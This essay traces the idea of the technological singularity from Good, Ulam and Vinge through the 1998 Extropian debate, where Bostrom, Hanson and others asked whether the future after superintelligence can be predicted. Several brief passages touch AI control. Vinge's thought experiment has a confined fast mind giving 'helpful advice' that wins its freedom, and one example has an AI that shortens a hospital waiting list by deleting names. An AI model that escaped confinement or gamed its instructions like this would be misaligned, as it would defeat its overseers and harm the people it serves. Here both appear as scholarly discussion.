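# The singularity as a limit to prediction, and the later turn to planning beyond it

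## Superintelligence, the singularity and the limits of foresight

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which minds more intelligent than any human take over technological progress. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that human models of the future fail past this point. Some early writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) concluded that people could plan how superhuman intelligence begins but nothing after that. Since then, researchers, policy groups and AI companies have published scenarios, governance proposals and roadmaps for the period that was supposed to be unpredictable. They have given several reasons for doing so, some better than others.

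### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. A single system that could draft a contract, debug a bank's software and then learn enough chemistry to run a laboratory would qualify, but a program that only plays chess would not. "Post-AGI" describes the period after such a system exists, whether or not anything smarter has followed. One post-AGI question is how people would earn an income once machines could do every office job, which arises even if the machines never become better than good human staff.

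A superintelligence is an artificial mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Chess programs already far surpass grandmasters at one game, while a superintelligence would also far surpass physicists, generals and investors in their own fields. *The question of urgency*, from the futurist site Transpolitica, treats superintelligence as a significantly more capable successor to AGI that, in some scenarios, arrives very shortly after it.

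Superintelligence does not require a humanlike mind. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined intelligence as an agent's capacity to efficiently achieve its preferences across many domains, which they expressed as optimization power divided by resources used. By this definition, if two machines reach the same result, the one that used fewer resources is more intelligent.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to shorten the waiting list and the AI deletes names from it. The AI has followed the instruction, but the hospital wanted patients to be treated sooner. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, praised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and described the general worry as machines that do what people ask but not what they really intend.

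Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff that lasted a weekend would be fast, and most people would call one that lasted fifteen years slow. Smoothness is separate from speed. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, notes that a takeoff can be continuous and still become very fast.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by machines improving machines. For example, an AI might find a cheaper way to train AI systems, and its successor, being a better researcher, would find the next improvement sooner. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this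 machine could design a better one, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some later quotations of Good leave out this condition.

Present-day accounts divide the feedback loop into several. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes loops in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. Training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory, so Forethought expects the software loop to have the shortest delays and probably to be the first that AI runs without humans. Software improvements alone might be enough to cause an intelligence explosion, but if they are not, the slower loops could still produce one.

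Whether a feedback loop explodes depends on how strongly past progress helps the next step. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sets out the standard equation, in which X is the stock of knowledge, g is a constant and φ is the strength of the feedback:

X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant. If φ is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If φ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and X becomes infinite after X₀^(1−φ) / (g(φ−1)) years, where X₀ is the initial stock. With X₀ = 1, g = 0.1 per year and φ = 2, that is ten years. Using such a model does not require believing in infinite knowledge. Sandberg thinks it can fit current or near-future growth well and then stop applying as factors missing from the equation take over.

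Machines might also become faster without becoming cleverer. Chalmers (2016) calls this a speed explosion and quotes arithmetic from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, measured in the time the researchers experience. Once the researchers are AIs running on those computers, each doubling halves the calendar time needed for the next, from two years to one year, then six months, then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so on paper infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent.

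### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The passage is Ulam's summary of the conversation, and he does not say which of them chose the term. Later writers tend to print it as von Neumann's own words, as Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* does.

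Ulam and von Neumann would both have known the technical meaning of "singularity". In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point where a function has no limit, finite or infinite. In any neighbourhood of the point, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. Ulam's sentence is about the end of a way of life and does not mention foresight or thinking machines, though the mathematics offers a suggestive image for a future nobody can extrapolate to. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann described a crisis of space, in which industry had kept expanding into new territory and the territory was running out. He was willing to speculate about the technology of the next quarter-century in order to deal with that crisis.

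Good (1959) already expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report written six years before his famous 1965 paper. He thought utopia or the extermination of the human race might follow, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In the 1965 paper he was more guarded about the more distant future. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that his own theory of the brain would explain part of its behaviour. But machines would design all the later ones, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This is already a limit to foresight, but a narrow one that begins one generation after the first machine and concerns only how the machines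 work.

In 1993 Vinge quoted both Good and Ulam, who had reported von Neumann's views. He thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, and that Good had recognised the possibility of runaway machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge tied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence and treated it as a barrier to understanding. He had already compared it to the centre of a black hole in a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*.

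### One word for several ideas

Others used "singularity" differently, and by the 2000s the word covered largely unrelated ideas. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these ideas into three schools and separated each school's modest core claim from a much stronger version.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological advances speed up later ones. On this view, people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong form of the view is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

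Yudkowsky names only Vinge as a proponent of the event horizon school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the present and be far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable.

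The intelligence explosion school of Good and Yudkowsky holds, at its core, that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process surges to superintelligence before reaching any physical limit.

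Yudkowsky mainly argues that the three schools' core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, Moore's law describes the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Someone who extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts both of the other schools. The event horizon school holds that such predictions are impossible, and the intelligence explosion school holds that progress would stop following that curve.

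Sandberg's survey, two years later, lists nine meanings of "singularity". Besides Yudkowsky's three, they include a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis brought on by growing complexity, and literally infinite progress, which he says few if any people find plausible. He agrees that the nine fall mainly into three groups: accelerating change, prediction horizon and intelligence explosion. He credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing this in 1998.

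Sandberg had earlier proposed three senses of his own, which the writer Damien Broderick reported in 1998, but they do not match Yudkowsky's three. The first is transcension, in which people change themselves into something completely different and unknowable by augmenting their bodies or copying their minds into computers. The second is the inflexion point, when progress stops speeding up. On a logistic curve, X′(t) = r(K − X(t))X(t), where K is the ceiling, growth is fastest when X reaches half of K and slows from then on. Yudkowsky rejected this sense, calling it a definition with no argument attached. The third is the wall, or prediction horizon, which is the date after which people cannot predict or understand much of what happens because it has become too strange.

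Broderick saw that a wall, or limit to prediction, can look from a distance like a transcension, which is a change in the world itself. The limit depends on the observer. If it was set by what people knew in 1993, it might move as they learn more, but it might stay where it is if the obstacle is the observer's limited intelligence rather than a lack of information.

AISafety.info reports that people who work on alignment no longer use the term "singularity" much. The ideas it covered are still discussed under separate names, which is an improvement because arguments for one are easily mistaken for arguments for another.

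### An explosion without a horizon

The claim that there will be an intelligence explosion is about how fast machines improve, while the claim that there is a prediction horizon is about what humans can know. In 1959 Good expected an explosion but showed little sign of believing in a horizon. He named two ways the explosion might end and said what he thought should be done about it. The strong version of the explosion thesis is even hard to reconcile with a strict horizon, because anyone who says that the ascent will continue until it meets physical limits is predicting what happens beyond the horizon.

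The prediction horizon does not require an intelligence explosion either. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch of Yudkowsky's, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt. Because people are poor at telling apart levels of intelligence below their own, the machines seem uniformly stupid for a long time before they pass the narrow human range. If humans cannot predict minds smarter than themselves, prediction fails at that point just as it would in an explosion.

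An intelligence explosion would widen the gap between humans and machines and leave less time to learn from intermediate systems, so someone who expects one has more reason to worry about how well people can predict the future. But this only makes prediction harder, and Vinge's conclusion needs a separate argument for why superhuman intelligence should make the future impossible to predict.

### What planning requires

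Wanting to predict what happens after superintelligence is not evidence that anyone can. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom grants that decisions on climate change, nuclear waste and research funding already rest on assumptions, often unstated, about humanity's long-term future. He adds that needing realistic pictures of that future does not mean we can form them.

People can plan for a future they cannot picture, however. Engineers choosing a site for nuclear waste cannot foresee who will live above it in ten thousand years, what language those people will speak or whether there will be any people. They still have good reason to prefer dry, stable rock. Their choice will have lasting effects, they know which kind of rock is safer, and they cannot leave the decision to their descendants because the waste already exists.

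Planning past superintelligence makes sense only if three conditions hold. First, something people do beforehand must still matter afterwards. Second, they must have some idea of the direction in which it will matter. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, whom Transpolitica cites as a forerunner of the discussion, wrote in 1873 of "singular points" at which an imperceptible push decides which of two valleys a traveller descends into. At such a point, a small act can decide the outcome even though nobody can predict what that outcome will be. Third, people need a reason to act themselves and in advance if a superintelligence that shared their aims could later make the same decision better.

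## What Vinge claimed in 1993

Vinge made such an argument, although readers have to supply one of its steps. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he taught mathematics at San Diego State University until he left in 2000 to devote himself to writing. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own work, he calls his January 1983 *Omni* piece "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". He set the idea out properly ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993.

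In that paper Vinge names four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on computer hardware, and he based his forecast on its steady improvement. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such machines for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), the reprint of the essay in *The Transhumanist Reader*, includes comments from 2003 in which he still called this range reasonable.

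Vinge knew that his forecast was uncertain. At a workshop in August 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, and that the machines might therefore fall short by a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, Vinge wrote, the singularity might never come. But his claim about foresight did not depend on the date. If superhuman machines arrived in 2090, people in 2089 would face the same question about how much they could predict.

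### The steps of the argument

Vinge does not number his premises, but the argument needs four steps:

1. Minds more intelligent than humans will drive progress, which will then go much faster.
2. That progress will include the creation of still more intelligent minds, on a shorter time scale.
3. A lesser mind cannot model a greater one.
4. So human models of the future fail once greater minds drive progress.

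He explained step 1 by arguing that simulating possible actions faster means solving problems faster. For step 2 he mostly shifted the burden of proof, writing that there seemed to be no reason why progress would not include better minds. He also thought that no government could halt the process, because every advance in automation brings a military, economic or even artistic advantage, and a country that banned an advance would only ensure that someone else got it first.

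Vinge never states step 3 outright in the essay and relies on comparisons instead. When he asks what happens a month or two after the singularity, or a day or two, he answers, "I have only analogies to point to". Yet the conclusion that people would fail to understand events depends on step 3, because steps 1 and 2 establish only a shortage of time. If a century of ordinary research arrived in a week, people would have no time to react, but they could read the results afterwards and understand them.

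Vinge states step 4 when he calls the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In *Technological Singularity*, the slightly changed text in *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) wrote "our old models", which leaves room for new ones. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on the idea in 1998. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. He likewise described a singularity as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description, and he denied that anything had to become infinite. A physicist whose equation breaks down at some point looks for a better equation, so the metaphor by itself does not show that people can know nothing about what lies beyond.

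### Animals and science-fiction writers

Vinge uses the comparison between humans and animals to make two points, one of which is about speed. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. A species tests a new trait by living or dying with it, so that, as Vinge puts it, "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that ran such simulations even faster would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He repeated the argument in 1998. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quoted it back to him and asked how closely progress follows the speed of the processors doing the thinking.

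Vinge also used the comparison to argue that superhuman minds would be beyond human control and comprehension. Good had imagined his ultraintelligent machine as docile, but Vinge replied that such a machine would be no more a tool of humanity than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The evidence for this part of the argument is thinner. People can compare the speeds of natural selection and mental simulation, at least roughly. But the claim that humans would understand superhumans as badly as rabbits understand humans is extrapolated from a single past case, on the assumption that the next gap in intelligence will resemble the last one.

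Vinge also drew evidence from his own field, "hard" science fiction, whose writers try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. He reported that more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place their unknowable futures millions of years away, but now even careful extrapolation reached the unknowable in the near future. Even an empire spanning a few planets already seemed to belong to the post-human era. He added that ideas which once took decades to become commonplace now took about eighteen months, although he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

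This limit to prediction affected Vinge's fiction. Salon (1999) reported that he set his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* in a period when computers were not yet sentient, and that he said the pace of real events had forced the change on him. In his 2003 comments, Vinge admitted that science-fiction writers had "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot.

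This shows that superhuman characters are hard to write, but not that nobody can know anything about superhumans. A novelist has to describe what particular characters do and make the reader care about it. A city planner, or someone deciding how to store nuclear waste, needs much less detail. Novelists wrote about superhumans anyway. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, his notes for a talk to a computing conference, Vinge (2005) estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventure had post-human or transhuman players somewhere in the background. He called Charles Stross's *Accelerando* one of the more interesting attempts at the "nearly impossible" task of writing a fun story about characters who are slipping beyond human understanding.

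### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguishes two ways of being smarter than a human. He introduces the first, thinking faster, while arguing that superhuman machines could not be safely confined. Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines so that people could inspect their results and use them safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's time, he argues, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. Ten years of the prisoner's thought would take about five minutes of the masters' time.

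Vinge called a human-like but very fast mind "weakly superhuman." He expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of years of experience for a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human.

Vinge wrote that strong superhumanity would require more than running a mind faster, though he found it hard to say what it would be like. He imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would produce any human insight. He assumed it would not, but allowed that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence concerned only the weak kind, a mind that is merely faster, and that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

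Step 3 depends on this distinction because only a strongly superhuman mind could reason in ways people could not follow. A weakly superhuman mind would think faster than anyone, but it would reason much as people do, so a patient person could work through its notes later. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, made a related point about "uploads", human minds copied into computers. If they gained only faster thinking, they "would not become much greater within themselves", even though the outside world would be dealing with a form of superhumanity.

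The dog example is a good argument that speed cannot replace the right kind of mind, but it doesn't settle whether humans would relate to superhumans as dogs relate to humans. Hanson thought that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in general terms, even if slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only points that led him to the opposite intuition.

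### Four strengths of the claim

Vinge describes what lies past the singularity in terms ranging from "surprise" to "unknowable". These terms express at least four different claims, and a planner would respond differently to each.

The mildest reading of Vinge's claim is that the future is unpredictable in detail. A harbourmaster cannot say on which day next winter's worst storm will arrive, but she knows what storms are like and builds a breakwater. Several passages in Vinge support only this reading. He expects the triggering event to surprise even the researchers who cause it, perhaps while they are "just tweaking some parameters", and he compares the process to an avalanche set off by something small.

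A stronger claim is that people cannot imagine the future beforehand. A medieval monk would not have thought of a search engine, but if shown one, he could have understood it as a very quick librarian with a very large library. The passages about the opaque wall fit this claim, because they describe people who tried to picture the future and could not. So does More's interpretation, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that "we cannot conceive of life after" that point. This would make forecasts unreliable, but people could still learn as events unfolded, if they had time.

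Incomprehensibility is a stronger limit than unpredictability, because it would remain even after someone had explained everything. A dog, for example, could never be taught what a mortgage is. Vinge's example of a dog mind run at high speed supports this reading, as does a sentence in which he imagines people living among benevolent machines in "a new universe we never really understood". He ends the essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's description of God as mind that has "passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". Even this limit applies only to people who do not become greater than human. In a later post, Vinge (1998) agreed that someone who did would see no such break, and he thought that augmented participants "might take it in stride".

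The strongest claim is that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable in principle, so no method can reveal anything about it. Vinge came closest to this claim when he said that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point", a remark quoted by Elon University. In the 1993 essay, he uses "unknowable" about writers whose extrapolations could go no further, and none of his arguments establish that the future is unknowable in principle. Steps 1 and 2 make detailed prediction harder, and step 3, if true, makes superhuman thought incomprehensible. But incomprehensible minds could still be predictable in some respects, just as a dog that cannot understand its owner's job may still know when its owner comes home.

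### What Vinge saw past the wall

After describing the singularity as a limit to prediction, Vinge spends a good part of the essay speculating about what might follow it. He writes that if people can neither prevent nor confine the singularity, the era after it could be "pretty bad." The human race might become physically extinct. Drawing on Drexler's writing about nanotechnology, he also suggests that governments with such powerful technology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

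Vinge suspected that extinction might not be the scariest possibility. He pointed to the many ways humans treat animals, and said a post-human world would still have jobs for minds of about human ability, for example inside automatic devices or as components of larger minds. Some of them might do nothing except process signals. Others might seem very human apart from a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today.

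In Vinge's best case, humans would become their own successors and treat kindly anyone who preferred to stay unaltered. People could then live as long as the universe allowed. But after a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person, so it would have to grow to go on living. He wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown enough, with the person it used to be.

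He also described strongly superhuman minds, which would communicate at varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Pieces of a self might merge with others or exist in several copies, and a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem. He concluded that ordinary ideas of good and evil would not fit such a world, because they assume separate, unchanging minds with only slow links between them. He still thought that some notions of ethics would apply, and that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost.

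Vinge reasoned from the circumstances superhuman minds would be in, which did not require him to work out what they would think. People can copy software, so a mind made of software might have copies. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards has a large advantage over them. Strict built-in rules would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the unrestricted machine. Any of these conclusions could be wrong, but people can argue about the reasons for them, which they could not do if life after the singularity were unknowable in principle.

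Vinge did not claim much authority when he described the post-human environment. In 1998 he wrote that he liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. In the notes for his 2005 talk, he used the line "A tadpole speculates on wetlands management" to introduce software after the singularity.

### How the claim changed after 1993

In Vinge's earlier conversations, most critics doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence. In Hanson's 1998 exchange, critics most often disputed the claim of unknowability. Vinge responded by reducing his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

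"Less understandable" allows for degrees. Vinge called this the mild form of the claim and thought it still very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he said that a more level-headed view, close to Hanson's, had seemed increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. On this view, a superhuman might have a conscious self no deeper than a human's, but extraordinarily good intuition fed by vast unconscious processes. He found such a creature fairly easy to imagine, since conscious thought is probably a small part of what goes on in a human mind too. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, but was puzzled that he still liked to use the word.

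Vinge was also less sure that a singularity would happen than his 1993 essay suggests. When asked for odds in September 1998, he ranked a very sudden takeoff as the most likely outcome. He ranked no singularity at all second, a scenario in which programmers never learn to manage complexity. In his 2005 talk, he advised his audience to deal with this uncertainty by working out several credible scenarios and then watching for symptoms of each, rather than believing any single grand projection.

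He offered four of them. In "The Machines Stop", civilisation has come to rely on semiconductors for everything, they fail, and computing collapses. In "Legacy Software Forever", hardware or software progress levels off and programmers spend their lives digging through old code. Vinge had a half-serious law for this case, that the effectiveness of software E grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware H:

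E = k · log H

Under this law, a millionfold improvement in hardware would bring only twice the software gain of a thousandfold improvement. "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement" is a future of computerised control over citizens, and Vinge said there was nothing mysterious about it. The remaining scenario is the singularity, which he considered "the most likely of the non-disasters". What came after it would be "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances.

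His language did not soften steadily, however. In 2007 he gave a talk for the Long Now Foundation entitled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" In *Vernor Vinge*, Brand summarised him as still expecting a singularity within a few decades, with an unknowable far side. "Unknowable" may be Brand's word or Vinge's own. Vinge seems to have used the strong word when discussing the idea in general and the weaker one when pressed.

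### Nudging an avalanche

After arguing that nobody can prevent the singularity, Vinge turns to what people can still do. "And yet ... we are the initiators," he writes. Small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and humans have the freedom to "establish initial conditions" that make later events less hostile to them than they might otherwise be. Vinge was confident that early acts would still matter after the singularity, but he adds that, as with avalanches, the right nudge may not be clear. Later strategies for AI took up the idea of initial conditions, and their hardest problem was always knowing which nudge was right.

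Vinge proposed intelligence amplification, making people smarter with better tools and closer links to computers, as a possible way to steer toward a better outcome. He listed projects ranging from mixed human and computer chess teams to implants that connect to the optic nerve. He had hoped this route would prove clearly safer than AI, but by the end he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. He warned that amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Because humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, he thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human.

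In the 2003 comments, Vinge said the value of planning depended on the speed of takeoff. In a hard takeoff, superhuman control arrives within a few hundred hours (about two weeks), which he thought would be very hard to plan for. The worst version was an arms race in which two states compressed decades of espionage into the last few hours. A soft takeoff would last decades, perhaps more than a century, and he considered it "much more amenable to planning". In his USENIX notes two years later, he used "soft takeoff" for a transition of only some years, and still thought there might be time to plan and to build good feeling with the new minds.

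Vinge made an exception to his horizon claim for slow transitions. Hanson had complained that the word "unknowable" stopped intelligent people from thinking past a certain point. Vinge replied in 1998 that, if takeoff is soft, "it is a matter of life and death" that we speculate about superhumans. Such speculation could save lives only if some of it had a fair chance of being right.

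## Early objections to an unknowable future

Some people who shared Vinge's expectations rejected the idea of a limit to prediction before he softened it. In September 1997, Dan Clemmensen defined the singularity on a mailing list as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, replied that this made the singularity depend on the observer. If he could make one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, no singularity would occur for him, even if machines were improving at enormous speed. He proposed keeping "singularity" for the acceleration and calling the limit to prediction "the horizon". He hoped the new name would make it harder to use the idea as an excuse not to think, a danger Drexler had warned about in an after-dinner speech.

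A year later, Hanson organised the first thorough test of Vinge's claim. It took place among the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. His notice, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998), limited each comment to 1,500 words. His invitation list included Good, Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, but none of them was among the 13 people who commented. Several of the 13 were science-fiction writers, and most of the others were well known on the Extropians' mailing list, where an open debate followed from 6 to 20 September 1998.

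### Bostrom on predicting and steering

Bostrom agreed with much of what Vinge had written and thought a singularity was one of the more likely futures. In his comment, published in the collection headed by the novelist Brin (2000), he distinguished three ideas: extremely fast technological development, superhuman AI, and unpredictability, meaning a time beyond which people can predict nothing except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom doubted the third, even if the first two proved true.

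He also pointed out that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they could not tell which present actions would improve it, so they would have no reason to try. Vinge had urged his readers to set good initial conditions, advice that was inconsistent with the strongest version of his claim. That version could still be true, even if it makes his advice pointless.

Bostrom offered two predictions about superintelligence. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he expected that people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. The first prediction conflicted with Vinge's suggestion that people see no sign of alien civilisations because those civilisations have become too weird to interact with.

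His most ambitious proposal was the track hypothesis. People will build the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. Unless they make a serious mistake, it will have the values they chose, and it will keep the most fundamental of them as it grows more intelligent. It will then have the technology to rearrange the world to suit those values. Someone who wants to know what the world will look like should therefore find out what the makers of the first superintelligence will care about.

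Bostrom thought that a fairly small number of values were likely to be common among the most influential people at that time. Each value would define an attractor, a state of the world containing as much of that value as possible. Once events began moving toward one of these states, they would continue until they reached it. If these people cared only about pleasure, for example, matter throughout colonised space would gradually be turned into whatever produces the most pleasure. Bostrom admitted that people might not be able to work out what that was or imagine how such extreme pleasure would feel. In this sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. People would still know the direction of events, which is often enough for planning.

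The hypothesis depends heavily on the makers succeeding. Bostrom mentioned a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches, and found it hard to see why anyone would build one. But someone could build one by accident, and if such accidents are likely, the makers' values are a poor guide to the outcome. Yudkowsky's comment contradicted another of Bostrom's premises. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to be better than people at working out what is truly good and more likely to act on it, and he thought it dangerous to give an AI arbitrary goals. If he was right, two teams with opposite values might end up with the same future. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to believe that a sufficiently intelligent being would revolt and adopt a worthier purpose.

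### Why goldfish do not understand people

Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison between people trying to understand posthumans and goldfish trying to understand people. The comparison assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that no creature can understand another far above it. Hanson thought the sciences of mind supported a different explanation of why goldfish don't understand people. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones. A goldfish cannot think abstractly about anything, so it understands a pebble no better than it understands a person. People can think abstractly, and they already know a good deal about minds. They might therefore understand in general terms what kind of mind a posthuman had, even if it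 surpassed them by as much as they surpass goldfish.

If this is right, posthumans will not be incomprehensible, although their behaviour may be hard to predict. Hanson expected human foresight to fade "into a fog of possibilities, as usual". An earlier post, *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998), suggested using existing concepts to imagine a zoo of possible minds, then asking when each would become feasible and which ones competition would favour. Anyone who thinks this exercise is futile has to believe that the world will start producing minds people cannot now imagine before it has built many of those they can, and that the unimaginable minds will be the important ones.

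Hanson also argued that humanity can understand more than any one person can, since groups already manage systems that no member could manage alone. Damien Sullivan, another of the 13, went further in the open debate. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and he argued that companies are already superhuman minds of a sort, so the singularity had arguably begun with language, money, writing and law.

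In *Re: The Singularity*, Sullivan (July 1998) gave a more technical version of Hanson's argument, writing that "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program if it has enough memory and time, and so can a patient person with pencil and paper. People who expect AI usually assume that minds are computations. If so, a person could, in principle, work through a superintelligence's computations too.

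This argument proves less than it seems to, because a clerk can carry out a tax program by hand, one instruction at a time, without learning any tax law. Sullivan himself allowed that the understanding might come too late, and compared people to an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day. Late understanding could still be useful to historians, but it would not help anyone who had to make a decision beforehand.

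Eugene Leitl, a regular on the list, questioned whether abstract thought was the last threshold. In the same exchange, Leitl (1998) wrote that insects perceive and represent vastly more than viroids (infectious strands of genetic material, simpler than viruses) do. He thought it presumptuous to suppose that no similar increase was possible above the human level. Hanson had no proof that such an increase was impossible, but he saw little reason to think that the concepts needed to understand new minds could not be explained to people. He admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him.

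Hal Finney, a software developer, accepted the comparison with insects but drew a hopeful conclusion from it. His argument opens the selection of posts from the debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Insects probably understand nothing, he wrote, so it is unfair to ask whether they understand humans. A better test is whether an insect's simple built-in model of the world works when there are humans in it. It often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have prospered around humans. Humans might likewise be able to draw simple conclusions about posthumans' behavior without understanding their thoughts.

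Finney's argument separates prediction from comprehension more clearly than Hanson's does. But insects adapted to a world of large animals over a very long time, as those that responded wrongly died. Even after that, moths still circle street lamps. People would have to get their first predictions about superintelligence right without that history of trial and error.

### What physics and mathematics rule out

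Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable and argued that people predict something whenever they give unequal probabilities to different possible futures. For example, nobody could be certain before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would defeat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability that he would. By this standard, the claim that people can predict nothing after the singularity is extreme, because it would require them to treat every possible future as equally likely.

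Nielsen argued that Vinge's idea rests on three hypotheses. The Dominant AI Hypothesis is that, within a few decades, AIs will dominate every area of life where human superiority has mattered. The Incomprehensibility Hypothesis is that, if this happens, people will be unable to predict what comes afterwards. The Defeatist Hypothesis is that new technology will make possible everything the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in predicting anything.

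Nielsen found the Dominant AI Hypothesis highly questionable. He argued that very intelligent beings may neither want to run everyone else's life nor be able to, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly dominate different things. Superintelligent machines might also fill a niche that people do not use, and the parts of human life they left alone would be about as predictable as before. Vinge thought this was possible and suggested that the machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck on Earth with humans.

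Nielsen disputed the Defeatist Hypothesis, arguing that people do not yet know what the laws of physics allow and can find out more without waiting for superintelligence. In 1982, for example, two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Mathematics also limits what a superintelligence could do. One problem, called Succinct Circuit Value, is to find the output of a potentially enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. No ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently in general, and Nielsen wrote that even modestly sized cases would demand impossible amounts of time and space.

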